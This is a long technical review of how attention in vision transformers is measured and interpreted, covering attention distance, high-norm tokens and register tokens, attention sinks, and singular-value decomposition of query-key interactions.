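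A score of 0.008 corresponds to 0.08 patch widths, and the nearest other patch is one full width away. This "local" head must therefore keep at least 92% of its patch attention on the starting patch, and it exchanges almost nothing between patches. The table reports only the lowest score among 64 heads. On CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten classes, the three techniques together lowered the minimum much less, from 0.317 to 0.199. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64-pixel images in 200 classes, random changes of colour and lighting replaced AutoAugment, and the minimum fell from 0.301 to 0.244. Santiago Toledo and Martínez trained each model once, so nobody knows how much these minima vary between runs.

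Gosthipaty and Paul measured attention distance on 1,000 ImageNet images and report that pretraining on a larger dataset made attention more global. Raghu and colleagues' seemingly opposite result concerns the lowest layers of much larger models, so both can be true, but more data does not always make attention more local. Gosthipaty and Paul also found less global attention in a model trained partly to imitate a convolutional network.

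### Contrastive and masked training

Park and colleagues compared contrastive training, which matches views of an image, with masked-image training, which fills in hidden patches. Their main examples were MoCo v3 for contrastive training and SimMIM for masked-image training, both ViT-B/16 models pretrained on ImageNet. In the later layers, MoCo's attention distance was much higher and its NMI much lower. MoCo's attention maps from two different starting patches showed almost the same object outline, while SimMIM's maps concentrated near the starting patch and on patches similar to it. DINO behaved like MoCo, and BEiT and MAE behaved like SimMIM.

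Xie and colleagues had found much the same by comparing heads in ViT-B versions of MoCo v3, SimMIM and DeiT, a supervised model. In MoCo and DeiT, the KL divergence between heads shrank with depth and almost vanished in the last three layers, so the heads there attended to nearly the same patches. In SimMIM, the heads differed in every layer, with some concentrating on a few patches and others attending widely.

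*A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It finds that, on a specified data distribution, transformers trained with MAE learn diverse attention patterns, while contrastive learning causes attention to collapse to global patterns.

Park and colleagues argue that collapse is partly a defect. If every patch collects the same mixture of vectors, attention adds nearly the same vector to each patch, which helps distinguish images but not the patches within an image. To test this, they retrained MoCo with masks that confined attention to a neighbourhood. As the neighbourhood shrank, a linear classifier on the frozen features became less accurate, but accuracy after fine-tuning (further training of the whole model on labels) improved. They also trained models on a weighted sum of both objectives. With a weight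 of 0.2 on the contrastive part, the combined model scored 42.2 on ADE20K, a benchmark for labelling every pixel, against 35.4 for SimMIM and 39.7 for MoCo. Its NMI stayed high in the early layers and fell only towards the last ones.

Layer averages can mislead, though. MoCo's third layer has an average NMI around or above SimMIM's because a few outlier heads have values close to 1, while attention in most of its heads depends little on the starting patch. The contrast between the models also narrows after fine-tuning, when NMI in SimMIM's later layers is much lower.

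Collapse in this sense also doesn't rule out some attention to separate objects. Caron and colleagues' DINO maps separated objects when drawn from chosen patches, and the average NMI could still be low if most test photos have a single main subject.

### Do patches on keypoints attend to each other?

Distance and entropy do not measure what the patches show. In *Demystify Self-Attention in Vision Transformers from a Semantic Perspective*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2022) took image content into account by using SIFT, a classical algorithm that finds distinctive points that stay recognisable when an image is rotated or rescaled. They called a patch with at least one such point a keypoint patch and studied a ViT-L/16, which has 24 layers of 16 heads.

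For each starting patch and head, they kept the patches whose attention weight exceeded a multiple of the average. They then computed a score between 0 and 1, the keypoints' share:

θ = K / (K + M)

K is the total number of keypoints in the attended patches, and M is the number of attended patches that contain none. When the starting patch contained a keypoint, the score rose rapidly with depth and stayed well above the score for other starting patches. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model mainly uses relations among keypoint patches.

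The formula inflates the score because it counts a patch with six keypoints six times and an empty patch once. Suppose a patch attends to five patches with six keypoints each and 15 patches with none. Only a quarter of the attended patches have keypoints, but θ is 30/45, or 67%. The gap between the two kinds of starting patch is more informative, since the same formula applies to both. But keypoints cluster on objects, so a keypoint patch tends to have other keypoint patches as neighbours. A tendency to attend to nearby patches would then produce a gap even if keypoints had no special relation to each other. Comparing pairs of patches at equal distances would show whether they do, but Wu and colleagues report no such comparison.

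They also removed patches and tested a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. When the highest-scoring patches were removed first, accuracy collapsed somewhere between 10% and 20% removed. Removing the lowest-scoring 5% raised accuracy from 81.3% to 82.7%, and with the lowest-scoring 40% removed it was still 81.1%. This shows that the scores separate important patches from unimportant ones, but not that attention between keypoint patches matters. The high-scoring patches probably cover much of the object, so removing them removes what the model is supposed to recognise.

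Wu and colleagues describe three stages as depth increases: attention is broad, then focuses on keypoint patches, then broadens slightly again. Part of this account relies on an entropy index that rescales the weights so that they no longer sum to 1. They also interpret the index inconsistently, first as high when attention is narrow and later as high when it is broad. Their curves for θ don't depend on the index.

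### Do the patterns hold in newer models?

The finding that late layers attend broadly has held up fairly well, except in models trained to fill in masked patches. There is less support for the claim that attention shifts steadily from local to global with depth.

*Teaching Matters* found that all last-layer heads were global in supervised, CLIP, DINO and MoCo models, while MAE and BEiT kept a mix of local and global heads. But every model had more global heads in its first layers, and attention distance then dipped around layers 3 to 6. *DnA* (2026) found a matching U-shape in the attention entropy of ViT-B on ImageNet, where attention starts out broad, sharpens in the early-to-middle layers and broadens again. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) likewise describes last-layer attention in CLIP ViT-B/16 as diffuse, spreading onto the background from patches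 as different as a bicycle frame and a shirt collar.

The best evidence on DINOv3, a self-supervised model introduced in 2025, comes from *Growing to See* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026), which trained 24-layer DINOv3 and MAE models on ImageNet. Some models had full depth from the start, while others began with four layers and grew by copying existing layers. Attention in DINOv3 went from local in early layers to global in later ones, and growing the model moved this change to earlier layers. The grown MAE models alternated between global and local attention in a pattern that matched the four-layer growth steps and persisted after long training at full depth.

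The MAE model grown by copying its last four layers each time also did better than the ordinary one. A linear classifier scored 63.6% on its features, against 60.3% on the ordinary model's. Both models had the same final architecture, objective and training data, so how attention distance changes with depth depends partly on how the network was built. Park and colleagues drew a single profile for each training method, which leaves out this effect.

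The overlap between heads also depends on training. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) shows that, in a photo of donuts in front of a box, every head of DINOv2 attended at least partly to the box. With an additional training objective, several heads each concentrated on a single donut. This is only one photo, but it fits the broader pattern.

### What else moves the numbers

A patch at the edge of an image has fewer near neighbours than one in the middle, so its attention distance tends to be larger. On a 14 × 14 grid of 16-pixel patches, the same uniform attention has a mean distance of about 161 pixels from a corner patch and 86 pixels from a central one. Averaging over all starting patches removes this bias from comparisons between heads, but comparisons between single patches, or between central objects and background at the border, have to correct for it.

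Border patches may also behave differently for reasons specific to them. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) studied models that supply position only through attention, by rotating queries and keys according to each patch's row and column. At the fifth of 12 layers, small classifiers could identify the row or column of border patches with 95–100% accuracy, compared with 14–56% for interior patches. In these models, the border appears to serve as a reference for position.

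Patch size affects both attention distance and entropy. A patch's right-hand neighbor is 16 pixels away in ViT-B/16 and 32 pixels away in ViT-B/32. A 224-pixel image has 196 patches in ViT-B/16 and 49 in ViT-B/32, so the maximum entropy is 5.28 nats and 3.89 nats, respectively. Dividing entropy by its maximum, as many researchers do, doesn't make the values comparable across grids. Attention spread evenly over 49 patches scores 1 in ViT-B/32 but 0.74 in ViT-B/16. Raising the resolution of the same picture has a similar effect, because it adds patches and lengthens distances in pixels.

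Like the maps, the distance leaves out the class token, and its value depends heavily on how researchers handle that token's share of the attention. Suppose the class token takes half of the attention in the row of four patches, and the patches split the rest in the same proportions as before. Santiago Toledo and Martínez rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, so the distance is still 9.6 pixels. Gosthipaty and Paul's code doesn't rescale, and would give 4.8. Without rescaling, a head can look more local merely because it attends more to the class token.

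Register tokens raise the same problem. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) found that the class token in a 12-layer DINOv3 gives 28.7% of its attention to registers at layer 11.

Models without such tokens may use an ordinary patch instead. In SigLIP, an image-text model related to CLIP, *Objects as Addresses* (2026) found a head that sends about a third of each patch's attention to a single patch. On the 14 × 14 grid above, sending a third of the attention to a corner patch would add about 54 pixels to the head's distance, even if the rest stayed on the starting patch. It would also lower the NMI, because part of every row would be the same. The head would therefore look global and partly collapsed, even though most of its attention was local and differed between patches.

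### Why the numbers don't show the effect on the output

Like the maps, all these measures leave out the value vectors. If every patch had the same value vector, a head in which each patch attended only to itself would produce the same output as one in which each patch attended to the opposite corner. Real value vectors differ, but a model can still have a large attention distance while that attention has little effect. In the last layer of a model that classifies from the class token, the patches' own attention has no effect on the class scores, however global it is.

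Raghu and colleagues measured how much this matters by computing which input pixels influence a token. In the later layers of ViT-B/32, the output of the attention step depended on the whole image, as the distances suggest. But after the model added that output to the residual stream, the token depended mostly on its own patch, so global attention changed it little.

Distance and entropy also do not measure direction. A head that attends three patches to the right and one that attends three patches down both have a distance of 48 pixels, but they carry different information. Mannes and colleagues withheld position from the first six layers of a ViT-B and restored it in the later layers, which then recovered much of the position information. When they also withheld position from head 6 in each of those later layers, recovery of row information fell by 5.2 percentage points and recovery of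 column information fell by 0.1.

Removing whole layers tests their effect on performance more directly than measuring attention does, but it changes more than head diversity. Xie and colleagues found that attention heads lost their diversity in the last layers of supervised models, so they removed final layers from a supervised model before fine-tuning it. With two to eight layers removed, it estimated human poses better than the full model and depth about as well. They take this as evidence that low head diversity makes a model less useful for later tasks. However, they measured diversity in ViT-B and removed layers from SwinV2-B, which computes attention inside small windows. The last layers of a classifier also specialise in its original classes, which could make them a poor starting point for pose estimation regardless of what their heads attend to.

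## Why do some background patches draw so much attention?

Attention maps of large vision transformers often show a few very bright patches in plain areas of the photo, such as sky or a blank wall. One of these patches can receive more of the class token's attention than any patch on the object. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that the tokens at these patches have unusually large norms.

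They noticed the problem because DINOv2 labels pixels and estimates depth well but works poorly with LOST, an algorithm that finds objects without labels by comparing patch vectors. The older DINO works well with LOST, and its attention maps have no such squares. DINO is the exception, since the squares do appear in maps from DINOv2, from DeiT-III (a later version of the supervised DeiT) and from OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation of CLIP.

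### Long vectors in empty places

A token's norm is the length of its vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Darcet and colleagues plotted the norms of patch tokens at the output of DINOv2's largest model, the 40-layer ViT-g/14. Most lay between 0 and 100, and a small separate group lay far higher. They set a cutoff of 150 by hand, and 2.37% of the tokens exceeded it. That would be about six of the 256 patch tokens this model produces for a 224-pixel image.

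The long vectors appear around layer 15, and only after about a third of training. Of six DINOv2 model sizes, only the three largest (Large, Huge and giant) had them.

Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours right after the first linear map, before patches exchange information. The patches that later became high-norm tokens resembled their neighbours much more than other patches did. They were also more often near the border, where photos tend to show background. Part of this spatial pattern was an unintended effect of the code, which shrank the grid of position vectors during training without smoothing it. As a result, high-norm tokens in the released model were especially common in vertical stripes. Smoothing removed the stripes but not the high-norm tokens.

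### What probes find in these tokens

Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single patch tokens. One probe correctly predicted the exact grid position of 41.7% of ordinary tokens, but of only 22.8% of high-norm tokens. Another reconstructed a patch's pixels less accurately from high-norm tokens, with an error of 25.23, compared with 18.38 for ordinary tokens.

Classifying the whole image from one randomly chosen token gave the opposite result. On a set of aircraft photos, the probe reached 79.1% accuracy with a high-norm token and 17.1% with an ordinary one. On ImageNet the gap was much smaller, 69.0% against 65.8%. The class token did better than both, with 87.3% on the aircraft photos and 86.0% on ImageNet.

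"Vision Transformers Need Registers" proposes that large models, once trained for long enough, reuse the tokens of redundant patches to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image. The probes show that the tokens contain such information but not that later layers use it, and much of the later disagreement is about whether they do.

### Register tokens

If the model lacks spare tokens, a natural fix is to add some. Darcet and colleagues added a few learned vectors, called register tokens, to the sequence after the first linear map. Registers pass through every layer like the other tokens, and the model discards them at the end. The training objective doesn't specify what they should contain.

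*Vision Transformers Need Registers* compares DeiT-III, OpenCLIP and DINOv2 models trained with and without registers. With registers, the patch tokens no longer had outlying norms, and in DINOv2 the registers had high norms instead. A probe on a register classified aircraft with 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% for high-norm patches in a model without registers.

The table gives each score without and then with registers. Object discovery is the percentage of images in which LOST's box matches an object.

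| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Pixel labelling, ADE20K | Object discovery, VOC 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 38.8 → 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 35.3 → 55.4 |

Registers barely changed classification performance but greatly improved object discovery for two of the three models, although DINOv2 still fell short of DINO's score of 61.9. The exception was OpenCLIP. Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on its value vectors and found that, even without registers, these lack the bright spots seen in its queries and keys. In OpenCLIP, a high-norm patch can apparently attract attention without passing on what makes its vector long.

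One register was enough to remove the visible squares. ImageNet accuracy kept rising as more were added, and Darcet and colleagues settled on four, which add less than 2% to the computation.

### The neurons behind the long vectors

Retraining a large model to add registers takes a lot of compute. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) looked for the part of an existing model that produces the high-norm patch vectors. They tracked the largest patch norm through OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 on 1,000 ImageNet images. The norm jumped at the MLP of layer 6, and the class token began attending strongly to single patches right after. Fewer than ten of that MLP's 3,072 neurons were consistently very active on the high-norm patch. The ones they plotted were active on all the high-norm patches in an image and on almost no others. In DINOv2 ViT-L/14, the jump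 came at layer 17 and involved fewer than 25 neurons.

To find these "register neurons", Jiang and colleagues first mark every token whose norm exceeds a threshold, which is 75 for OpenCLIP. For each neuron in the layers before the high norms appear, they average the activation over the marked tokens, and they keep the ten neurons with the highest averages. To move the effect, they run the model again, copy each register neuron's highest activation in the image to a token of their choice, and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The chosen token then gets the high norm and the attention. They could arrange high-norm tokens in the shape of a heart this way. Random neurons had no such effect, even when given the register neurons' activations.

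The same step can move the effect out of the image altogether. Jiang and colleagues append one extra token, initially all zeros, and send the activations there, with no training. They call it a test-time register. For DINOv2 ViT-L/14 the results were:

| Measure | No registers | Trained registers | Test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 86.3 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| Pixel labelling, ADE20K | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
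| Object discovery, VOC 2007 | 32.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 |
| Overlap of attention map with object | 38.3 | 33.9 | 38.9 |

The untrained token recovers nearly all of the gain in object discovery. In the last row, maps from the model with trained registers overlapped the objects less than maps from the model with no registers, though they classified more pixels correctly (91.4% against 87.6%), so clean-looking maps don't always match the objects better.

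Moving the high norms also gives a causal test of whether a high-norm token loses its local detail. CLIP often misclassifies an object when someone writes the name of another class on it. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms onto the patches with the writing, the success rate of this attack fell from 50.5% to 7.5%. Painting over the writing in the image instead lowered it to 7.6%.

They studied mainly two models, and considered only neurons, so attention layers or position vectors may also contribute.

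### Do the original claims hold for other models?

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Darcet and colleagues' claims on the original model families and on two models that merge patches between stages, Swin and the Pyramid Vision Transformer (PVT).

In DINOv2-G, the giant model, the bright squares in the attention map were high-norm tokens. In DINOv2-L, some bright squares had no counterpart in the map of norms, so Baxevanakis and colleagues distinguish high-attention tokens from high-norm tokens. The distinction is useful, but the DINOv2-L example may depend on where they measured the norms. They measured them at the output of the last layer, but that layer computes attention from its input, and Jiang and colleagues found that the largest norms in DINOv2-L drop between the layer's input and its output.

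**Model size predicts high-norm tokens within the DINOv2 family but not across families.** DINOv2-G had them, while the small and base DINOv2 models did not. DeiT-III-H and the two largest OpenCLIP models had them too, but so did much smaller models, including OpenCLIP-B, DeiT-III-S and most PVT models. The outliers in OpenCLIP-B had larger norms than those in the larger OpenCLIP-H. DINO had none. Darcet and colleagues also note that OpenCLIP and DeiT-III have high-norm tokens at size B.

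The high-attention spots in the background appear on redundant patches. This pattern held in DINOv2-G, DeiT-III-M and OpenCLIP-B, but it was weak in Swin-S, absent in PVT-b2 and reversed in DINOv2-S.

**These patches lose local detail and carry global information.** The table gives probe results for ordinary tokens and for the 2% with the highest norms. Pixel errors are comparable only within a row.

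| Model | Position accuracy (%) | Pixel error | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 45.5 / 7.6 | 337 / 926 | 50.0 / 68.3 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8 / 8.2 | 573 / 984 | 59.2 / 69.5 |
| DeiT-III-M | 7.5 / 7.1 | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2 / 79.0 |
| DINOv2-S | 28.1 / 19.2 | 383 / 522 | 55.6 / 57.0 |
| Swin-S | 19.4 / 13.4 | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.1 / 76.2 |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8 / 100 | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.3 / 63.5 |

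DINOv2-G fits the claim on every measure. OpenCLIP-B and DeiT-III-M fit it on pixels and classification, but their position probes hardly work for either kind of token. Swin-S and PVT-b2 each contradict it on at least one measure. Taking a fixed 2% of tokens also produces "outliers" in any model. DINOv2-S has no separate group of long vectors, so its row only compares somewhat longer vectors with somewhat shorter ones. PVT-b2's perfect position score may also mean little. Its final grid has 49 cells, so the top 2% is about one token per image, and if that token always sits in the same cell, a probe can memorise the cell.

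**Registers clean the maps without lowering accuracy.** Baxevanakis and colleagues could test this only on DINOv2, the one family with public models both with and without registers. Registers cleaned the maps of DINOv2-G, and at all four sizes the models with registers were 0.4 to 0.7 points more accurate. Adding the registers to the final classifier's inputs, alongside the class token and the average patch, did not reliably help, so whatever global information they hold probably overlaps with what the classifier already has.

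### Storage, sink or constant?

Darcet and colleagues propose that the model uses these background patches as spare storage. A rival explanation is that they are attention sinks, a term from research on language models for tokens that absorb much of the attention regardless of their content. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that sinks are typically the first tokens of a text in language models and often uniform background patches in vision transformers. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) summarises the usual account, in which a sink's key acts as a bias and its value vector is close to zero.

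This could be useful because softmax makes each row of attention weights sum to 1, so a head has to put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. If it puts 0.9 on a token whose value vector is almost zero, its output shrinks to about a tenth of what the other tokens alone would have given, almost turning the head off. The missing spots in OpenCLIP's value vectors fit this account well.

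The third candidate is massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates of a few tokens' vectors. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in language models they emerge abruptly in a single layer, much as the norms did in Jiang and colleagues' vision models. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) argue that massive activations give the affected tokens nearly constant vectors, which act like extra parameters of the model, whereas sinks adjust the output of individual heads. The two often occur in the same tokens mainly because of pre-norm, the layout that normalises vectors before attention. When Sun and colleagues removed it, the two stopped occurring together. ViT-B/16 also uses pre-norm, but their work was on language models and did not test whether the two also separate in vision transformers.

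If these patches store information about the image, their contents must vary from image to image, whereas a constant would stay the same. Jiang and colleagues ran a test that comes close to deciding between the two explanations. Setting the register neurons to zero in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. They then gave each attention head one fixed extra key and value, averaged from test-time registers over 1,000 images, and accuracy returned to 71.3%. A constant is therefore enough for classification in this model, even though a probe can read the image's class from the tokens.

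Large DINOv2 models seem to differ. SINDER, a paper on repairing DINOv2, argued that high-norm tokens don't depend on the image, since their vectors are almost identical across images. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, found that register vectors in the giant model are also almost identical across images, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9989. But a few huge coordinates dominate that figure. Layer normalisation scales them down before attention, and the remaining coordinates can still vary.

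Lappe and Giese then let the class token attend in the last layer to only patches or only registers, and compared the resulting representations with the normal ones. In the small and base models, patches alone reproduced the normal representation almost perfectly, but in the giant model, registers alone came closer. Their similarity measure subtracts the average over images, so leaving out the registers should have made little difference if they supplied only a constant. The difference was large, which suggests that giant models pass image-specific information through registers. The storage explanation may therefore be right for DINOv2-G, and the constant-bias explanation for OpenCLIP-B.

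*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) adds less than it first appears to about what these tokens contain. The study split the vectors in layer 8 of DINOv2-small into separate features. Register features matched objects and other high-level concepts, while features of high-norm patches matched texture and background. Removing the five most active register features lowered the similarity to the model's normal patch vectors by 48.17%, compared with 0.31% for the high-norm patches. But removing the five least active register features lowered it by 47.05%, so the choice of register features made little difference. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found no real high-norm tokens in DINOv2-small.

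Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, dispute that the long vectors are the root of the problem. In a supervised ViT, the patch most similar to the class token lay inside the object's box in 42.7% of images, against 68.4% for a convolutional network. Registers removed the long vectors but left the figure at 41.5%. Masking the half of the patches most similar to the class token did not reduce accuracy, so those patches were mostly dispensable. They argue that training on whole-image labels, combined with global attention, spreads information about the object into the plentiful background patches. Restricting attention to small windows in every layer of a ViT-Small raised the share from 50.1% to 59.8%, but lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%. These results measure patch similarity rather than attention, but they show that registers don't remove every bias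 towards the background, which is a broader problem than the bright squares.

### What to check first in an attention map

Before interpreting a bright patch, a reader should check whether its token has a far higher norm than the others. The reader should measure the vectors entering the mapped layer, since the last layer's output can hide the outliers. If the norm is high, the brightness is poor evidence of what the patch shows, and adding a register at test time is an easy way to redraw the map without it. This may change only the map's appearance. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* found that, in some vision-language models, removing a sink altered the map but left the answers nearly the same.

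If a model has registers, its attention map will look clean, but the map leaves out the class token's attention to the registers, so the size of that share is worth checking. Lappe and Giese found that the class token attends mostly to patches in the small and base DINOv2 models, but gives more of its attention to the registers in the large and giant ones. For one photo in the giant model, they compared the patches' contribution to the last attention layer's output with the whole output. The cosine similarity was −0.0092, so the patches contributed almost nothing in the direction of the whole output.

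## What makes one patch attend to another?

An attention weight shows how much the patch on a dog's ear attends to the patch on its eye, but not why. The eye patch may get a high weight because it shows an eye, because it lies just below the ear, or because every patch in the image attends strongly to it. To separate these causes, researchers decompose the score from which the weight is computed, which is the dot product of the ear patch's query and the eye patch's key.

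### From one score to 64 modes

A head computes its queries and keys from the same token vectors. If x(i) is the normalised vector of token i, then q(i) = x(i)W_Q and k(j) = x(j)W_K, where W_Q and W_K are learned matrices with 768 rows and 64 columns in ViT-B/16. Their dot product is

q(i) · k(j) = x(i) W_Q W_Kᵀ x(j)ᵀ = x(i) W x(j)ᵀ

The two learned matrices affect the score only through their product, W = W_Q W_Kᵀ. W is a 768 × 768 matrix, but its rank is at most 64 because queries and keys have only 64 entries each.

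Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits such a matrix into simple pieces. Take the vector v₁ of length 1 for which W v₁ᵀ is longest, and let σ₁ be that length and u₁ its direction. Subtract σ₁u₁ᵀv₁ from W and repeat with the remainder. Each new u is perpendicular to the earlier ones, each new v is too, and after at most 64 steps nothing remains. The score is then a sum:

q(i) · k(j) = Σₙ σₙ (x(i) · uₙ)(x(j) · vₙ)

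Each term, called a mode, has a query direction u, a key direction v and a strength σ, the singular value. A mode raises the score when the query token's component along u and the key token's component along v have the same sign, so it pairs −u with −v as well as u with v.

For example, take a head that works on vectors of two numbers, with

W = [[3, 4], [−0.8, 0.6]]

The SVD gives a first mode with σ₁ = 5, u₁ = (1, 0) and v₁ = (0.6, 0.8), and a second with σ₂ = 1, u₂ = (0, 1) and v₂ = (−0.8, 0.6). Let the ear token be (1, 2) and the eye token (2, 1). With the ear as the query, the first mode contributes 5 × 1 × 2 = 10 and the second 1 × 2 × (−1) = −2, for a score of 8. With the eye as the query, the contributions are 22 and 0.4, for a score of 22.4. The score for the eye attending to the ear is therefore much higher than the score for the ear attending to the eye.

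The individual entries of a query have no fixed meaning, because one can multiply a head's queries by any invertible matrix and undo the change in its keys without altering any score. The modes also stay the same, so Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, proposed interpreting each mode as a pair of features, one in the query token and one in the key token.

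They leave out the constant vector (bias) that some models add to each query and key because it doesn't depend on the input, but its effect on the score does. A constant added to every query adds its dot product with each key to the score, which raises the scores of some tokens by the same amount for every query. This could help a background patch attract attention from the whole image, and the modes of W would not capture this effect.

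### Similar or dissimilar patches?

People often describe attention as grouping, in which each patch attends to similar patches. Pan and colleagues tested this on 16 models from six families: the original ViT, DeiT, CLIP, DINO, SimMIM and I-JEPA, a self-supervised model that predicts internal vectors instead of pixels.

They first examined attention maps on the Odd-One-Out dataset, which has 2,001 images, each showing a group of similar objects and one that differs. For each image, they took one patch on the odd object and one on the similar objects, and measured how much of each patch's attention went to the same kind of object, to the other kind and to the background. In most models, attention to the same kind dominated in the early layers, while attention to the background and to the other kind grew with depth.

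Part of this growth may have little to do with context. The measure adds up attention over areas, so if the objects cover 10% of an image, a head with uniform attention puts 90% on the background, and attention often spreads out in late layers. The measure also counts attention to high-norm background patches as attention to the background, whatever those patches contain.

Their other test avoids both problems because it uses only the learned weights. For each mode they computed the cosine similarity between u and v. A value of 1 means the mode matches tokens with the same feature, 0 means it pairs unrelated features, and a negative value means it pairs opposite ones. They then averaged these similarities over each head's modes, weighting each mode by its singular value. In the two-number example both modes have a cosine of 0.6, so that head tends to attend to similar tokens.

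The average was high in early layers and fell with depth, reaching 0 by the middle layers in some models. In DINO, DeiT, the huge ViTs and the pretrained SimMIM, it rose again in the last few layers. Pan and colleagues' introduction describes this late change as a turn towards dissimilar tokens, but their results and explanation indicate a turn towards similar ones. They suggest that the last layers reflect the training objective most directly. Reconstructing masked patches requires consistency between neighbouring tokens, whereas classification requires evidence from different parts of a scene. Fine-tuning SimMIM on ImageNet labels removed its late rise, which supports this explanation.

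Token vectors from different images also tend to point in somewhat similar directions, so a positive cosine partly reflects this. When Pan and colleagues subtracted this baseline, the decline with depth remained, but the preference for similar tokens was weaker.

### Which features do the modes pair?

To see what a mode responds to, Pan and colleagues found the eight ImageNet validation images in which it produced the largest scores. They coloured each patch red according to its component along u and cyan according to its component along v. The red regions attend to the cyan ones, so information moves from cyan to red.

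In early layers the modes mostly responded to colour and texture, and sometimes to position. Later ones paired parts of objects, or whole objects. In the DINO ViT-B/16, Pan and colleagues describe these examples:

| Layer, head and mode | Query region | Key region |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 4, 1 | Animal's face | Eyes, nose and mouth |
| 7, 2, 3 | Lower part of a car | Upper part of the car and wheels |
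| 8, 9, 2 | Fish or other object in someone's hand | The person |
| 10, 9, 1 | Kettle | Its background |

They suggest that attending to the person could add the attribute "being held" to the fish tokens. That is plausible, but the scores only show that the fish patches attend to the person. The examples also come from a model with 9,216 modes. Each is based on eight of 50,000 images, so they show what a mode does at its most extreme rather than on a typical photo.

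Pan and colleagues also compared modes with the labelled objects in ADE20K. A mode's query and key directions were more likely to pick out the same object in early layers than in late layers, though the results varied a great deal between models.

All of this assumes that a singular vector corresponds to something the model represents, which SVD alone doesn't guarantee. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied when this assumption holds. They trained a small one-head model whose features were all known, and rewarded the head for attending whenever the query contained one particular feature and the key contained another. After training, the head had a single large singular value, whose u and v pointed along those two features. When they used 20 such pairs among 100 features, all the pairs lined up with modes.

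They also proved that the match is exact if the features spread evenly in all directions. If the spread is uneven, the mode can tilt away from features that overlap with its target. A mode for "eye" might then respond best to eyes without fur around them. Singular vectors are also always perpendicular, so a head that uses two overlapping features can't give each its own mode unless training has made the features perpendicular, as it did in the small model. Franco and colleagues found further evidence of alignment in the language models GPT-2 and Pythia, but did not test vision transformers.

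### Separating position from content

The car example is also ambiguous because the mode might match a car's lower half to its upper half, or the bottom of any image to the middle. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by splitting each token into parts before applying the modes.

They take the token vectors at one layer for many images and write the vector at position p in an image as a sum:

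x(p) = mean + position(p) + content(p, image)

The mean is the average over all images and positions. The position part is the average over all images at position p, minus the mean. The content part is the remainder. Suppose one entry of the vector is 8 at the top and 1 at the bottom of one image, and 4 at the top and 3 at the bottom of another. The mean is 4, and the averages at the top and bottom are 6 and 2, so the position parts are +2 and −2. The content parts are +2 and −1 in the first image and −2 and +1 in the second.

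The labels "position" and "content" are only approximate. Photos tend to have sky at the top and the main subject in the centre, so the average token at a position also reflects what usually appears there in photos. "Content" includes everything that differs between images, whether or not it has a meaning a person would recognise.

Doshi and colleagues checked the split with linear probes that predicted a token's exact grid position. They used 5,000 ImageNet images, or 1.28 million tokens in 256 possible positions for DINOv2. On the full token vectors, the probes were almost perfect in the early layers of both models and about 20% accurate in the deepest layers. In layers 5–8, they were much more accurate for DINOv2 than for the other model. On the content parts alone, they did no better than chance.

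The probe result for the content parts is weak evidence that they contain no information about position. Subtracting each position's average makes every position's new average zero. A linear classifier can then do no better than chance on the images used for the subtraction, provided the classes are equally common, so the result confirms that the subtraction was done correctly. A nonlinear probe might still find position in the content parts, for instance from how much the vectors vary at each position.

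The split also applies within each mode. Each token is a sum of three parts, so its component along u or v is also a sum of three parts, and a mode's contribution to a score is a sum of nine products. In the earlier example, the strong mode contributed 5 × 1 × 2 = 10. Suppose the ear's component of 1 is 0.8 from position and 0.2 from content, and the eye's component of 2 is 0.5 from position and 1.5 from content.

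| Ear (query) | Eye (key) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Position | 5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 2 |
| Position | Content | 5 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 6 |
| Content | Position | 5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Content | Content | 5 × 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.5 |

Most of the match here comes from combining the ear's position with what the eye patch shows. Doshi and colleagues square such contributions to get an energy for each combination, and squaring discards whether a term raised or lowered the score. They also average the two combinations that mix position with content, so we can't tell from their figures which of the two tokens supplied the position.

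### A supervised ViT and DINOv2 compared

Doshi and colleagues applied the method to all 12 layers of a supervised ViT-B/16 and of DINOv2-B/14 with registers. They plot the energy shares but give no percentages. In both models, the content–content combination had the most energy, followed by content–position. Together they made up most of the total, especially in deeper layers. DINOv2 had more content–position energy than the supervised model in every layer.

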